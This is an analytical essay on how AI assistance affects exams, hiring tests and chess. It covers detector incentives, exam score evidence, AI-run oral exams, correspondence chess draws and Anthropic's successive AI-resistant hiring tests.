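A small example shows how the detector can backfire. Suppose an author's own draft has arguments worth 10 points and two clumsy stock phrases, each of which lowers quality by 1 point. Writing it takes 1 unit of extra effort. The AI's draft has better arguments, worth 12 points, but six stock phrases. The detector flags any text with a stock phrase, and the penalty is 20 points. Removing both phrases from the author's draft takes 4 units of effort, and removing all six from the AI's draft takes 6.5, because most of the work in either case is combing through the text to find them.

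| | Author's own draft | AI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Without a detector | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 | 12 − 6 = 6 |
| With a detector, after editing | 10 − 1 − 4 = 5 | 12 − 6.5 = 5.5 |

Without the detector, the author writes by hand, because the AI's stock phrases outweigh its better arguments. The detector forces the author to remove stock phrases from either draft, and once they are gone the AI's draft is better, so the author switches to it. Nobody would do this editing without a detector, because for either draft the effort outweighs the gain in quality. Raising the penalty from 20 to 2,000 changes nothing, since the edited text is never flagged. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that a detector can still increase AI use however severe the penalty becomes.

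They also worked out when a detector cannot increase AI use. If editing is impossible, people can avoid the detector only by using less AI. The same conclusion holds, roughly speaking, if each additional phrase takes at least as much work to remove as the one before. In the example, if every phrase took 2 units of work to remove, editing the AI's draft would take 12, and the author would go on writing by hand. A detector also cannot increase AI use if the feature it looks for makes the work better.

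A detector can lower quality even when it reduces AI use. Suppose another author writes a draft with arguments worth 6 and no stock phrases, while the AI's draft has arguments worth 12 and four stock phrases. Without a detector, the author submits the AI's draft, whose quality is 12 − 4 = 8. Now suppose a lenient detector allows up to two stock phrases, and editing takes too long to be worthwhile. The author gives half the work to the AI, and the resulting text has arguments worth 9 and two stock phrases, so its quality is 9 − 2 = 7. A journal that wants better papers is worse off, although a teacher who wants the student to do more of the thinking might be pleased.

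These results show that such writers can exist, but not how many there are. In the model, people also know exactly where the detector's threshold lies. The first example applies only to an author whose honest draft the detector would flag, and AACR's figures suggest that good detectors now rarely flag text written without AI. But people respond to the risk they perceive, and human readers, like the admissions officers Isley and colleagues tested, make far more mistakes than the software. An author who worries about such readers has a reason to edit honest prose. Someone who already uses AI for part of a text could also decide to let it write the rest if the whole text needs disguising anyway.

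The model reassuringly predicts that a detector never increases the feature it measures. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for signs of this in the abstracts of computer science papers on arXiv from 2013 to 2025. In each of nine three-year periods, they took the 100 words whose frequency had changed most and counted how many had risen and then fallen. Far more style words did so from 2022 to 2025 than in any earlier period, while words for research topics changed much less. Authors may have learned to avoid words that suggested they relied on a chatbot. Newer chatbots may also use those words less, and the researchers do not claim to have separated the two causes.

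Under the model, flags fall whether people use less AI or edit more carefully, so the brief dip at the AACR journals does not prove that reviewers obeyed the ban even for a few months. Reagle had the same difficulty interpreting the drop in flagged reading responses.

Cheating is easier to police in chess because the detector measures move strength, which is what cheats use an engine to improve. A player who deliberately mixes in weaker moves to avoid suspicion loses part of the advantage, so even successful evasion reduces the gain (g). But a student who removes the words typical of a chatbot from an essay keeps its arguments and probably its grade.

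## What it costs to keep AI out

A student in a supervised exam has no chatbot draft to disguise, so nobody has to check the prose for AI use afterwards. Universities, professional bodies and employers have been returning to supervision for this reason. Princeton scheduled 168 take-home final exams in spring 2025 and 49 a year later (Topaz and Bahl, 2026, *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*). Supervision takes staff time, and some candidates cannot easily get to the room. A short test also leaves out much of what a long assignment can show.

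### What a drop in scores proves

Topaz and Bahl studied a welfare economics course at Brown University. After a shooting on campus in December 2025, its professor, Roberto Serrano, offered the midterm as a take-home exam for the first time. Students had eleven hours to complete a two-hour closed-book exam and were on their honour not to use outside help. The 86 students averaged 96 out of 100, while Serrano's earlier midterms, which he said were easier, had averaged between 65 and 80. Many students proved one result with the same convoluted argument, which ChatGPT also produced when Serrano gave it the questions.

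Serrano then announced a supervised final and said he would void the midterm if the two sets of grades did not roughly match. Of the 86 students, 27 dropped the course or skipped the final, and about 22 of those had perfect midterm scores. The other 59 averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the final.

Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI. Others blamed anxiety, a harder final or luck. Topaz and Bahl tested those explanations on the published scores. If the final was simply harder, most students' scores should have dropped by similar amounts, and those who did better at home should still have tended to do better in person. In classes simulated on these assumptions, the correlation between a student's two scores was about 0.4 to 0.7, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the real class, the correlation was 0.06, and one student gained 4 points while another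 lost 100.

The two exams clearly measured different things, but the scores do not show why. Chatbot answers on the midterm could explain the difference, and so could a final that tested largely different material. Topaz and Bahl could not estimate how many students cheated or identify any who did. The shared argument is better evidence of AI use, though study partners could have passed it to each other. Serrano voided the midterm for everyone and made the final worth 80% of the grade, so he didn't have to prove that anyone had cheated. Students who had honestly earned high midterm marks lost them too.

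Large score gaps also appear where cheating with AI can't be the main cause. *Cheat sites and artificial intelligence usage in online introductory physics courses* (2023) compared online and on-campus exams taken by 221 students, who averaged 29 points lower on campus. They reported 8% AI use and 23% internet use in the online exams. Even if they understated both, other websites and the easier conditions at home probably explain much of the gap. *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025) reports a gap of about 30 points between take-home quizzes and a supervised exam in a Python course with 41 students. The course allowed AI at home, so students could score higher there without breaking any rule on AI.

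A gap between average unsupervised and supervised scores is a poor measure of cheating. The correlation between the scores is more useful to a teacher, because it shows whether marks earned at home still predict what students can do alone. Topaz and Bahl cite a pre-ChatGPT study of roughly 2,000 students during the pandemic, which found a correlation of 0.59. Wang, Xia and Ye (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, made the same comparison for mathematics students at Wenzhou-Kean University in China. Homework still partly predicted exam results in courses built on routine procedures, but this relationship collapsed in more advanced courses. Handwritten homework was no more resistant than online homework, presumably because students can copy out a chatbot's solution by hand.

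The largest study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), compares testing conditions instead of following the same students. It uses records from the mathematics platform ALEKS to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that require work inside the program. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. Students also sped up on word problems in ALEKS placement tests, but only when unsupervised.

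Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at randomly assigned questions that tested what students had retained. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. The true fall in supervised tests could be as small as 2% or as large as 44%, but a change in the curriculum or in the students should have moved both results in the same direction. Students seem to have been learning less while their unsupervised scores improved, which is a stronger reason for supervision than a gap in one class.

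### Moving the marks into the room

Because of AI, UiT The Arctic University of Norway replaced a take-home exam with a supervised one in a compulsory course on organisation and leadership. From 2021 to 2024, students took the exam at home with any resources they liked. In 2025, they took it in person without notes or devices. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) compares the grades of all 1,066 students. The main examiner, grading criteria and type of question stayed the same. Ansari reports that failure rates ranged from 2.1% to 5.7% in the take-home years and reached 18.4% in 2025.

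The share of top grades hardly changed, as one would expect if the take-home exam had been passing students who could not do the work alone, while the best students never needed the help. But the university took away books and notes along with the chatbots, and the 2025 students were a different group. The examiners did discuss the risk of marking the 2025 answers down for rougher prose. The extra failures also don't measure cheating, because the take-home exam had allowed AI.

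The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 250,000 members worldwide, had been supervising its remote exams over the internet. It stopped selling places in remote on-demand exams on 4 November 2025, and since March 2026 it has held its scheduled exams in centres. It makes exceptions for countries that have no centre and for a diploma in sustainability, which remains available remotely everywhere. ACCA cites concerns about the security of remote exams "as technology evolves", but its statement does not mention AI. Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* reports the view of ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, that online safeguards can no longer keep pace with cheating methods, particularly those that use AI.

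Chess.com reached nearly the opposite conclusion when it made remote monitoring compulsory in its prize events. But the site can also check whether a player's moves are improbably good, so a cheat who gets past the cameras still risks exposure. Accountancy examiners can tell much less from the answers themselves, because a well-prepared candidate's correct answer looks like a chatbot's. ACCA therefore had to rely more on cameras that a candidate at home could work around.

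In Britain, a report covered in Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* recommends that universities also return to in-person assessment. This goes further than ACCA's change, because many university tests were already unsupervised.

### Oral exams, with and without a human examiner

Students can do their work at home and explain it under supervision in an oral exam. When computing teachers discussed the format at an online workshop, their most consistent objection was that it is hard to scale (*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?*, 2026). In one introductory computing course, 21 staff gave 628 students two five-minute oral exams each, which took about 180 staff hours (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, *Explain Your Code*, 2026). The conversations account for about 105 of those hours, so each exam needed about 3.6 more minutes of staff time.

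Splitting oral exams among many examiners makes it harder to treat students alike. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews earlier experience with oral exams in computing and finds that consistency depends on giving examiners a script. In courses with hundreds of students, where teaching assistants ran the exams, students' stress fell after the first exam.

Sarne and colleagues replaced the human examiner with an AI system for all 247 students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Students could use AI to write their programs. Each student then booked a slot, sat at a locked-down computer and had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about specific lines of the submitted code. One model asked the questions. A second marked the code without seeing the exam, and a third marked the transcript without direct access to the code. The answers counted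 for three-quarters of the grade and the quality of the code for the rest. The system ran 546 exams across three exercises, and model fees averaged at most $1.37 per exam.

On the third exercise, students' oral marks had no detectable correlation with the quality marks for the same code (−0.07), but they did correlate with students' average grades across the degree (0.42). The course's automatic tests did not help tell students apart, since the median score was 100. Good code had become poor evidence that its author understood it, even though nobody had broken a rule. But Sarne and colleagues did not compare the AI examiner's oral marks with a human examiner's. A student who writes clear explanations quickly might do well both in this exam and across a degree without understanding the program better than a classmate.

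The system also made mistakes. Students filed 23 appeals, and staff upheld 16, including all five that challenged the oral mark. In the third exercise, the teaching staff supplied a faulty file, and the model marking the code deducted points for the fault from 148 of 216 students. A model can repeat one flawed judgement across two-thirds of a class, whereas tired human examiners make scattered errors. This error was also easy to find and correct, and the course added 7 points to the code mark of every affected student, whether or not they had appealed.

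*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes spoken final exams at New York University's Stern School of Business, with 36 students in one term and 37 in the next. Three models marked each transcript separately, then revised their marks using one another's reasoning. Marking cost about $0.29 per exam in the first term and $0.96 in the second, on top of a $99 monthly subscription for the voice system. For more exams than such a subscription covers, Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate a cost of about $3.40 per half-hour exam.

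The first version had faults that a human examiner would probably have avoided. Told to choose one of eight case studies at random, the AI chose the same one in six of the first seven exams, so later students could have guessed which one they would get. It also asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns. Ipeirotis and Rizakos moved the random choice into ordinary code and added a check that made the AI rewrite turns with several questions, which cut the share of such turns to 11%. The share of survey respondents who found the exam more stressful than a written one fell from 83% to 63%. NYU has since opened the system to other institutions, and NYU Stern's *Viva* page reports more than 2,500 students at over 20 universities.

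### A course of 300 students

One examiner who gives 300 students a 15-minute oral exam each spends 75 hours in conversation, or twelve and a half days at six hours a day. If changeovers and notes take another 3.6 minutes per student, as in the 628-student course, the total rises to 93 hours. *Experiences with Remote Examination Formats in Light of GPT-4* (2023) instead allows ten extra minutes around each interview, which would bring the total to 125 hours.

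Written exams take staff time too. By the 2023 estimates, setting an open-book exam takes a working day and marking it takes 20 minutes per student, which comes to 108 hours for 300 students. Six invigilators at a two-hour sitting would add 12 hours.

At Bar-Ilan's highest rate, model fees for an AI examiner would be $411 for 300 exams. Staff still have to write the exam and its marking scheme, which took four to eight hours at NYU. At Bar-Ilan's 5% appeal rate, there would be 15 appeals. If each takes half an hour, and staff also review samples of the recordings as Bar-Ilan's instructor did, total staff time is about 20 hours.

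| Format | Staff hours for 300 students | What the hours cover |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised written exam | 120 | Setting, marking and six invigilators |
| 15-minute oral exam, one examiner | 93 to 125 | Conversations, changeovers and notes |
| AI examiner | About 20, plus up to $411 in fees | Writing the exam, appeals and checking recordings |

At $25 an hour, the rate Ipeirotis and Rizakos used for human graders, the written exam costs $3,000, the oral about $2,300 to $3,100, and the AI version about $900. These figures exclude the cost of building the software and setting aside a room, which would be in use for 100 hours with one workstation and three students an hour. The number of invigilators and the time per appeal are assumptions, but changing either would not alter the ranking by cost much.

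An oral exam takes a large course about as much staff time as the written exam it could replace, because the examiner can do most of the marking during the conversation. The workload grows when a department adds orals and keeps marking everything else. Orals are also harder to organise, because written scripts can go to ten markers at once, wherever they are. At the University of Melbourne, some academics marked scanned papers while travelling to conferences, according to HEPI's *How the University of Melbourne moved to digital in-place exams at scale*. A course that wants one examiner to judge all 300 oral exams needs that person for two or three weeks.

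### What a short test leaves out

University Affairs' *Reconsidering the value of exams in the age of AI* lists validity, along with logistics and security, among the limits of supervised exams. A two-hour exam gives a teacher little evidence of whether a student can plan a project, follow up a source that contradicts their argument, or improve a weak first draft. The Norwegian study also acknowledges that an exam forbidding AI tests students under artificial conditions, since many graduates will use it at work.

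Some students also perform worse than they should under pressure. Topaz and Bahl cite reviews that put the correlation between test anxiety and university students' achievement test results at −0.24. Anxiety would then account for about 6% of the variance in scores. That is a modest distortion across a class, although it could cause a very anxious student to fail. The correlation comes from comparing more anxious students with less anxious ones, so it does not show what happens when a university moves a whole class from coursework to exams.

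An oral exam on work a student has already done answers part of the validity objection. The student can spend a month on a program, and the examiner then only has to check whether the student understands it. At Bar-Ilan, the average of a student's two oral marks correlated with their degree average at 0.47, which was within the range for final grades in three semester-long programming courses. About half an hour of questioning indicated a student's general standing roughly as well as a whole course did.

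This is good evidence that short oral exams can support a grade, but not that they measure persistence or planning. A student who let a chatbot design the program could study the result for an evening and defend it well. Nobody can supervise a three-month dissertation from start to finish, so a department that wants graduates to have written one can question them about it but has to accept some doubt about who planned it. Sydney accepts that doubt in its two-lane approach and relies on supervised tests elsewhere in the degree to certify students.

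### Getting to the room

Coursework and remote exams helped students who work, care for relatives, live far from a campus or have disabilities that make a fixed date difficult. For this reason, the essay *The off-ramp* argues that the two-lane approach rolls back years of progress towards inclusive education. Universities are also adding exams while 68% of British students have part-time jobs during term. Inside Higher Ed (2025) reports a warning that universities risk overassessing students whose study time is already shrinking.

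ACCA says that most of its candidates already chose exam centres, that it has centres in more than 90 countries, and that it can provide for disabled candidates there. This works for someone who needs extra time or a separate room. It helps less if a candidate cannot leave home or lives a day's journey from the nearest centre. ACCA's exception depends on whether a country has a centre and does not mention how far away the candidate lives.

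Massey University in New Zealand, which teaches many of its students at a distance, has gone back to in-person exams for many courses, according to AcademicJobs' *Massey's Bold Move Back to Traditional Exams*. Meeting disabled students' needs in a supervised exam also takes staff time. Many universities have seen large increases in the number of students with approved accommodations, such as extra time, according to University Affairs. The 120 hours given above for a written exam don't cover separate rooms or second sittings.

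Flexible scheduling can remove some of the burden, though Bar-Ilan's students all still had to travel to the same room. They could book any slot within three weeks, and staff granted every request to take an exam later. The system automatically gave extra time to students entitled to it, so they didn't have to mention their disability at the exam. Students could also choose Hebrew or English, and 22 of them took at least one exam in English. One student's answer came out garbled after a switch between the two languages, and staff accepted the student's appeal.

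The NYU students could take their exams anywhere, at any time in a nine-day window, and they praised this flexibility most. Some students with anxiety-related accommodations found the AI less stressful than an ordinary exam. Some international students knew the material but struggled to explain it aloud in English under pressure, and typing their answers, as at Bar-Ilan, would suit them better. Because students chose where to take the exam, NYU could not control the room. It asked them to record themselves with a webcam, which is close to the arrangement that ACCA abandoned.

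### Who watches the room

Supervision is also a form of policing, and it has to keep out phones, earpieces and AI glasses. Bar-Ilan tried to do this without an invigilator. The computers blocked other programs, students left their belongings in a corner, and two cameras recorded everything, though the door stayed unlocked. The course instructor watched about five minutes of each hour of footage at double speed, which came to roughly eight hours for all 546 exams.

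The instructor found no violations, but the check was too light to show that there were none. If a student looked at a hidden phone for one minute, the sampled footage had only about a one in ten chance of including it. A typed exam also makes copying easier, because a student can type out an answer from a hidden screen without having to sound natural. The announced cameras may still have deterred students who did not know how little of the recording anyone would watch.

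Supervision still involves the work of policing, as its critics say, but it produces better evidence than AI detectors do. An invigilator looks for a phone or a second person, and an honest student can easily avoid having either in the room. It is harder for an honest writer to avoid sounding like a chatbot to a detector. Supervision can therefore raise the chance of catching a cheat without much increasing the risk of wrongly accusing honest people.

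### Back to face-to-face interviews

Employers faced the same problem once interviews moved online. By August 2025, Google, Cisco and McKinsey had brought back face-to-face interviews at some stage of hiring, according to Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (2025), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would hold at least one round in person "just to make sure the fundamentals are there". *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2025) reports that McKinsey asks its hiring managers to meet each candidate in person at least once.

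Axios also reports an estimate from Coda Search/Staffing, a Dallas recruiter, that its clients' requests for face-to-face interviews rose from 5% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. That is a sixfold increase, but one firm's estimate is weak evidence about employers in general. Recruiters told reporters that some candidates solved coding tasks with AI off-screen and others read its answers aloud.

Employers also want to know who they are talking to. SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals, describes scams that use fake identities and sometimes deepfakes, and cites a forecast from the research firm Gartner that one in four candidate profiles will be fake by 2028. Meeting in person confirms who the candidate is, whether or not they used AI, and Axios points out that it also protects applicants from scammers posing as employers.

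One in-person round is much cheaper than supervising everyone, because only the finalists have to attend. But applicants who cheat earlier can still take places on the shortlist, even if the in-person round keeps them from getting the job. Suppose an employer uses an online test to choose 10 finalists from 200 applicants, and six of the 10 passed it with hidden AI help. If all six fail in person, the employer has four people left to choose from, and six honest applicants who deserved an interview never got one. Testing people in person earlier would prevent this, but it would require many more interviews and more travel for applicants who may have to take time off from another job.

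## If everyone may use AI, what is left to measure?

The six applicants who cheated their way onto that shortlist had a reason to hide their AI use only because the employer's test was meant to be taken without help. If the employer let all 200 applicants use AI, it would still have to pick ten, and the scores would help it choose only if they still differed.

Suppose five applicants would score 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 without help, and any of them can submit an AI's answers for the whole test. Each then gets their own score or the AI's, whichever is higher.

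| AI's score on the test | What the five applicants score |
|---|---|
| No AI allowed | 30, 45, 60, 75, 90 |
| 50 | 50, 50, 60, 75, 90 |
| 80 | 80, 80, 80, 80, 90 |
| 95 | 95, 95, 95, 95, 95 |

A weak AI hides differences only among the weakest applicants, which hardly matters to an employer looking for the best. A strong AI hides all differences unless some applicants can improve on its answer. A test that permits AI therefore measures what people add to the AI's work, so the task must leave room for improvement and enough time to make it. Correspondence chess leaves almost no room for improvement, and in a hiring test at Anthropic, applicants ran out of time to improve on the AI's answer.

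### Chess with engines allowed

Correspondence players choose their moves at home. In the 32nd world championship final they had 50 days for every ten moves, which no organiser could supervise. Under the International Correspondence Chess Federation's rules in force from January 2026 (ICCF, 2026), an event can count towards players' ratings only if it allows computers, so nobody has to study the moves for signs of an engine, as Chess.com does. The federation still polices other things, such as players with more than one account. Lockwood (2025), in *ICCF Services Director's Report to Congress*, thinks it may eventually need software to detect duplicate accounts.

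Players used to win correspondence chess events by wide margins. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. Engines did not end this at once, because a hard-working player could still look further ahead. In one of Edwards's games, the engines of the time favoured a line that kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame White could not win. Edwards won with a different move, whose advantage lay too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017 Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new move that at first glance loses a piece.

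Engines based on neural networks then closed most of the gap. Edwards won the 32nd final, which ran from June 2020 to October 2022. In one game he describes from it, the plan was to lure a black pawn forward until White's rooks could break through. Getting the pawn to the fifth rank took dozens of moves. Luring it one step further would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. Edwards tried something else and drew anyway.

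Edwards took the title on tie-breaks with 2 wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Players drew 119 of the final's 136 games, and one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. The other 16 players drew 116 of the 120 games they played against one another.

No one won a game through play in the 33rd final, which ended in August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, counts 126 draws and ten wins, all ten by default because the former world champion A. S. Dronov died during the event. Six of Dronov's 16 opponents had already drawn with him, and they finished on 8 points. The ten whose games with him were still in progress finished on 8.5 and shared the world title. Their scores differed from the other six players' only because their games with Dronov had lasted longer. Under the 2026 rules, officials will generally judge a dead player's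 unfinished games instead of awarding wins by default. If they had judged these ten to be draws, all 17 players would have tied.

The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players because the federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part. By August 2026, 54% of the final's games had finished, all as draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The federation has postponed the 35th final to 2027 and hopes to find 17 players by then.

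*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence chess tournaments now end in draws. That leaves too few wins to show who is better. Suppose an ordinary finalist wins 1% of games and the best player wins 2%. The best player would still have a 72% chance of winning none of 16 games, while two or three of the other 16 players would typically win one.

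Lesser events have the same problem. In one semi-final group of a German anniversary tournament (ICCF, *BdF-75 /SF 2, 75yearsBdF /SF 2*), eleven players shared first place. They drew all 55 games among themselves, and each had one win because an opponent ran out of time. But in another semi-final group (ICCF, *BdF-75 /SF 5, 75yearsBdF /SF 5*), players won a few games outright, and the winner finished half a point ahead.

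Top chess players without engines still make mistakes and beat each other. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) calls the ninth game of December's title match in Geneva the most error-ridden so far and the most enthralling. The challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, had won two games by then and led Gukesh Dommaraju by two points. The players sat in the same room, so the organisers could enforce a ban on engines.

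Correspondence chess is good evidence that permitting assistance removes the gain from hiding it, and equally good evidence that permission can remove most of the contest. It does not show that a ban on engines would have worked better, because nobody could have enforced one on players at home with weeks to think, and honest players would have lost to opponents who secretly used them. One reader who disliked what engines had done to the game conceded, in a comment on Nickel's article, that organisers could monitor engine use only through statistics.

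### Why people still enter

Correspondence chess still attracts players. The first stage of the world championship had 221 players in 2026, up from 180 the year before. But norm tournaments, in which players earn the results they need for a title, had 1,000 players in 2025, down from 1,086 in 2024, and 406 in the first half of 2026, down from 504 in the first half of 2025. In 2024, entries to the five strongest classes of these tournaments rose by 74.5% while entries to the five weakest fell by 29.6%, and Tani could not explain why.

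Titles may be part of the attraction. Frerichs (2026), in *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress 2026*, counts 841 new titles in the 14 months to May 2026, or about 60 a month, compared with 462 in the previous 12 months, or about 39 a month. The number of new senior international masters, one rank below grandmaster, rose from 21 to 119. If many more players earn a title while nearly all top games end in draws, an outsider can probably infer less about a player from the title. Some of the increase in titles may be due to the federation's new rating system, however.

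Lockwood puts the market for correspondence chess at "no more than a few thousand worldwide", a tiny fraction of the number who play on Chess.com, which bans engines. A game that can last two years would never draw as many players, whatever its rule on engines. Those who do enter may be satisfied with working through a hard position with an engine, and may not mind sharing first place. But an employer who uses a test to choose between applicants has a problem if eleven of them tie for first.

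### Scoring something besides the result

ICCF officials put the problem on a Congress agenda around 2010, under the title "Draws in Modern CC." Since then, players have tried to find something else to score.

Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist from Slovenia, blames the way tournaments count draws. In his system a win earns 5 points and a loss 0. In a draw, the player with more material left on the board gets 3 points and the other gets 1, or each gets 2 if their material is equal. ChessBase's *Surya Ganguly and Sam Shankland to play match with unique scoring system* (2024) describes a trial of the idea between two grandmasters. In November 2025 Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, started a tournament of 13 players and 78 games on the federation's server, using Rutar's points to break ties. The 33rd final took almost three years, so this tournament may not have a winner yet.

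Rutar expects livelier games, because Black would count an equal draw as a success, giving White a reason to avoid lifeless openings. Some readers of Nickel's article disagreed. One pointed out that the player with less material is sometimes winning, and predicted that nobody would risk a sacrifice any more. Material is also easy for a program to count, so if it starts to decide tournaments, players can set their engines to protect it. Equal draws might then become as common as draws are now.

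A second idea is to reward players for predicting their opponents' moves. ICCF (2025) includes this "prediction criterion" in its rules as an optional tie-break, and BdF's *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband* (2025), a news list from the German correspondence federation, announced an open tournament that uses it. The score could reflect how well a player understands the opponent, but it could also reward having similar software, because an opponent who plays the engine's first choice is easy to predict with the same engine.

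Another option is to change the game. Chess 960 shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, which makes databases of known openings much less useful, though players can still consult engines. The federation's Chess 960 World Cup final finished in June 2026, and KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) reports that it still needed an additional tie-break. Several players had also lost games on time, which distorted the standings.

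### A hiring test that Claude kept passing

Chess has a natural limit, since the best play by both sides seems to lead to a draw, but an engineering problem can leave room for improvement long after an AI has produced a good answer. The test that Tristan Hume designed for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, relied on this. Hume explains in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that in late 2023 Anthropic was buying far more computing hardware than before and needed engineers who could make software run fast on it. More promising people applied than its staff could interview, so Hume spent two weeks designing a take-home test. Over 1,000 candidates have now completed it, and dozens of them work at the company.

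Candidates receive a slow program and a simulated chip similar to those AI companies use, and rewrite the program to finish in as few clock cycles as possible. They originally had four hours. Anthropic normally asks applicants to do take-home tests without AI, but Hume allowed it here because engineers would use AI in the job and a long problem was harder for a model to solve completely. He also included many separate possible improvements, so that a result would not depend on a single insight and even strong candidates would not finish.

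The test worked well for about a year and a half. The highest scorer in the first group soon found a way round a software bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, with high scores but little on their CVs. These cases are encouraging, but an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done, and Hume gives no figure for how closely scores matched later performance.

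By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better to hand the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone's four-hour result, though the test could still pick out the very best people (third row of the table above). Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version of the test there. The new version had a two-hour limit because candidates found it hard to set aside four hours, which delayed hiring.

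The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped, as most people do, at what looked like a hard limit on memory speed. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found a trick to get around the limit. Within two hours it had matched the best human score, which belonged to a candidate who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

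Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume expected a ban to be hard to enforce. He also thought that since people still played a vital part in the team's work alongside Claude, there ought to be a way for them to stand out in a test that allowed it. Others suggested passing only candidates who did substantially better than Claude alone. Hume thought this would fail because people usually spend half of the two-hour test reading the problem. By then Claude would be far ahead, and a candidate's best strategy might be to sit back and watch it work.

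Hume next tried a harder problem from the team's own work, about rearranging data on a chip. Opus 4.5 found a solution that Hume had not thought of. Hume changed the problem to rule out that solution, and the model solved the new version when it had longer to think. Engineers have struggled with this problem on many kinds of computer, so the model had plenty of examples to learn from.

Hume then gave up on realism. The current test consists of puzzles modeled on the programming games of the studio Zachtronics. Candidates write very short programs with a tiny, awkward set of instructions. Hardly anyone programs this way, so models have had few examples to learn from, and Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume gave it. Candidates get no debugging tools, so they must decide whether to build some or have an AI do it, and Hume counts that decision as part of what the test measures. Early scores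 matched the quality of candidates' past work well. Hume still regrets the loss of realism, writing that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have".

### How long such a test can last

Hume introduced the puzzles as resistant to the Claude of the day and wondered how long they would hold. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and there is reason to doubt that the puzzles will last long. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models succeed about half the time on largely software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Hume's puzzles are deliberately unlike ordinary software work, so a model that can do such tasks could still fail them, but each earlier version of the test lasted only until a better model arrived.

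A longer test would once have helped. In January 2026 the best human solution to the original problem, with no time limit, was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced. But Claude also improved with more time. Opus 4.5's solution took 1,790 cycles in a casual session, about the best a person had managed in two hours, and 1,487 after eleven and a half hours. With an improved set-up it got down to 1,363. If applicants needed more than 27 hours to show what they could add, 1,000 of them would spend more than 27,000 hours on the test, or over thirteen years of full-time work. Few applicants would do 27 hours of unpaid work for one employer.

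Someone who favours permission could reply that identical scores are useful information. If every applicant with Claude produces an equally good program, the employer has no reason to care which of them does that task, and can choose on other grounds or leave the task to Claude. This is a good answer where the test resembles the whole job, but a poor one where it covers only the part that AI does well. It also doesn't help a chess federation, which exists to find a winner, or a university, since a degree is supposed to be evidence about the graduate.

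### Judgement, checking and explanation

Hume writes that performance engineers at Anthropic now track down difficult bugs, design systems, work out how to verify that code is correct, and make Claude's code simpler. Hume finds these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. An employer can observe them in a new recruit over several months, but that is too late to inform the hiring decision.

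The episode with the memory limit shows that it was still valuable to judge whether a better answer existed. Claude had stopped, and Hume pointed out that there was one. An examiner could test this judgement by giving candidates a model's finished work and asking whether it is worth pushing further. But Hume knew the answer in advance, and most candidates who didn't had stopped at the same place as Claude.

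The ability to check AI output is easier to score. Suppose an examiner hands out 20 statements by an AI, four of them false, and asks candidates which ones to trust. A candidate who accepts everything scores 16. A candidate who catches three of the errors and wrongly rejects one true statement scores 18. These marks are close even though the first candidate caught no errors, so the examiner should report missed errors separately.

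Testing whether candidates can find errors in AI output gets harder as AI improves. If only one statement in a hundred is false, a candidate has to check about 1,000 statements to encounter ten errors. The examiner can plant errors instead, but these may be easier to spot than real ones. Candidates who are allowed to use AI in the test can also ask a second chatbot to do the checking, a weakness Lin saw in similar assignments.

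Watching people use AI can change how they use it. Freelancers in Almog's study turned down correct advice when an evaluator could see how often they relied on the AI. A candidate in an interview that permits AI has the same reason to look independent. An interviewer who wants to see good judgement should therefore mark the final answer and tell candidates so, though a similar assurance did not fully persuade the freelancers.

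Explanation is the most practical of the three to score, as long as the person explains without AI. The Bar-Ilan course did this by questioning students on locked-down computers, and their answers showed differences between students that automatic tests of their AI-assisted programs did not.

Live interviews can work in the same way. In 2023 Hume wrote an interview question meant to depend more on problem-solving than on knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic still asks it, because its other live questions are no more resistant to AI. An interviewer can at least ask the candidate to explain each step and see whether the explanation is the candidate's own.

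## What is lost when written applications stop counting

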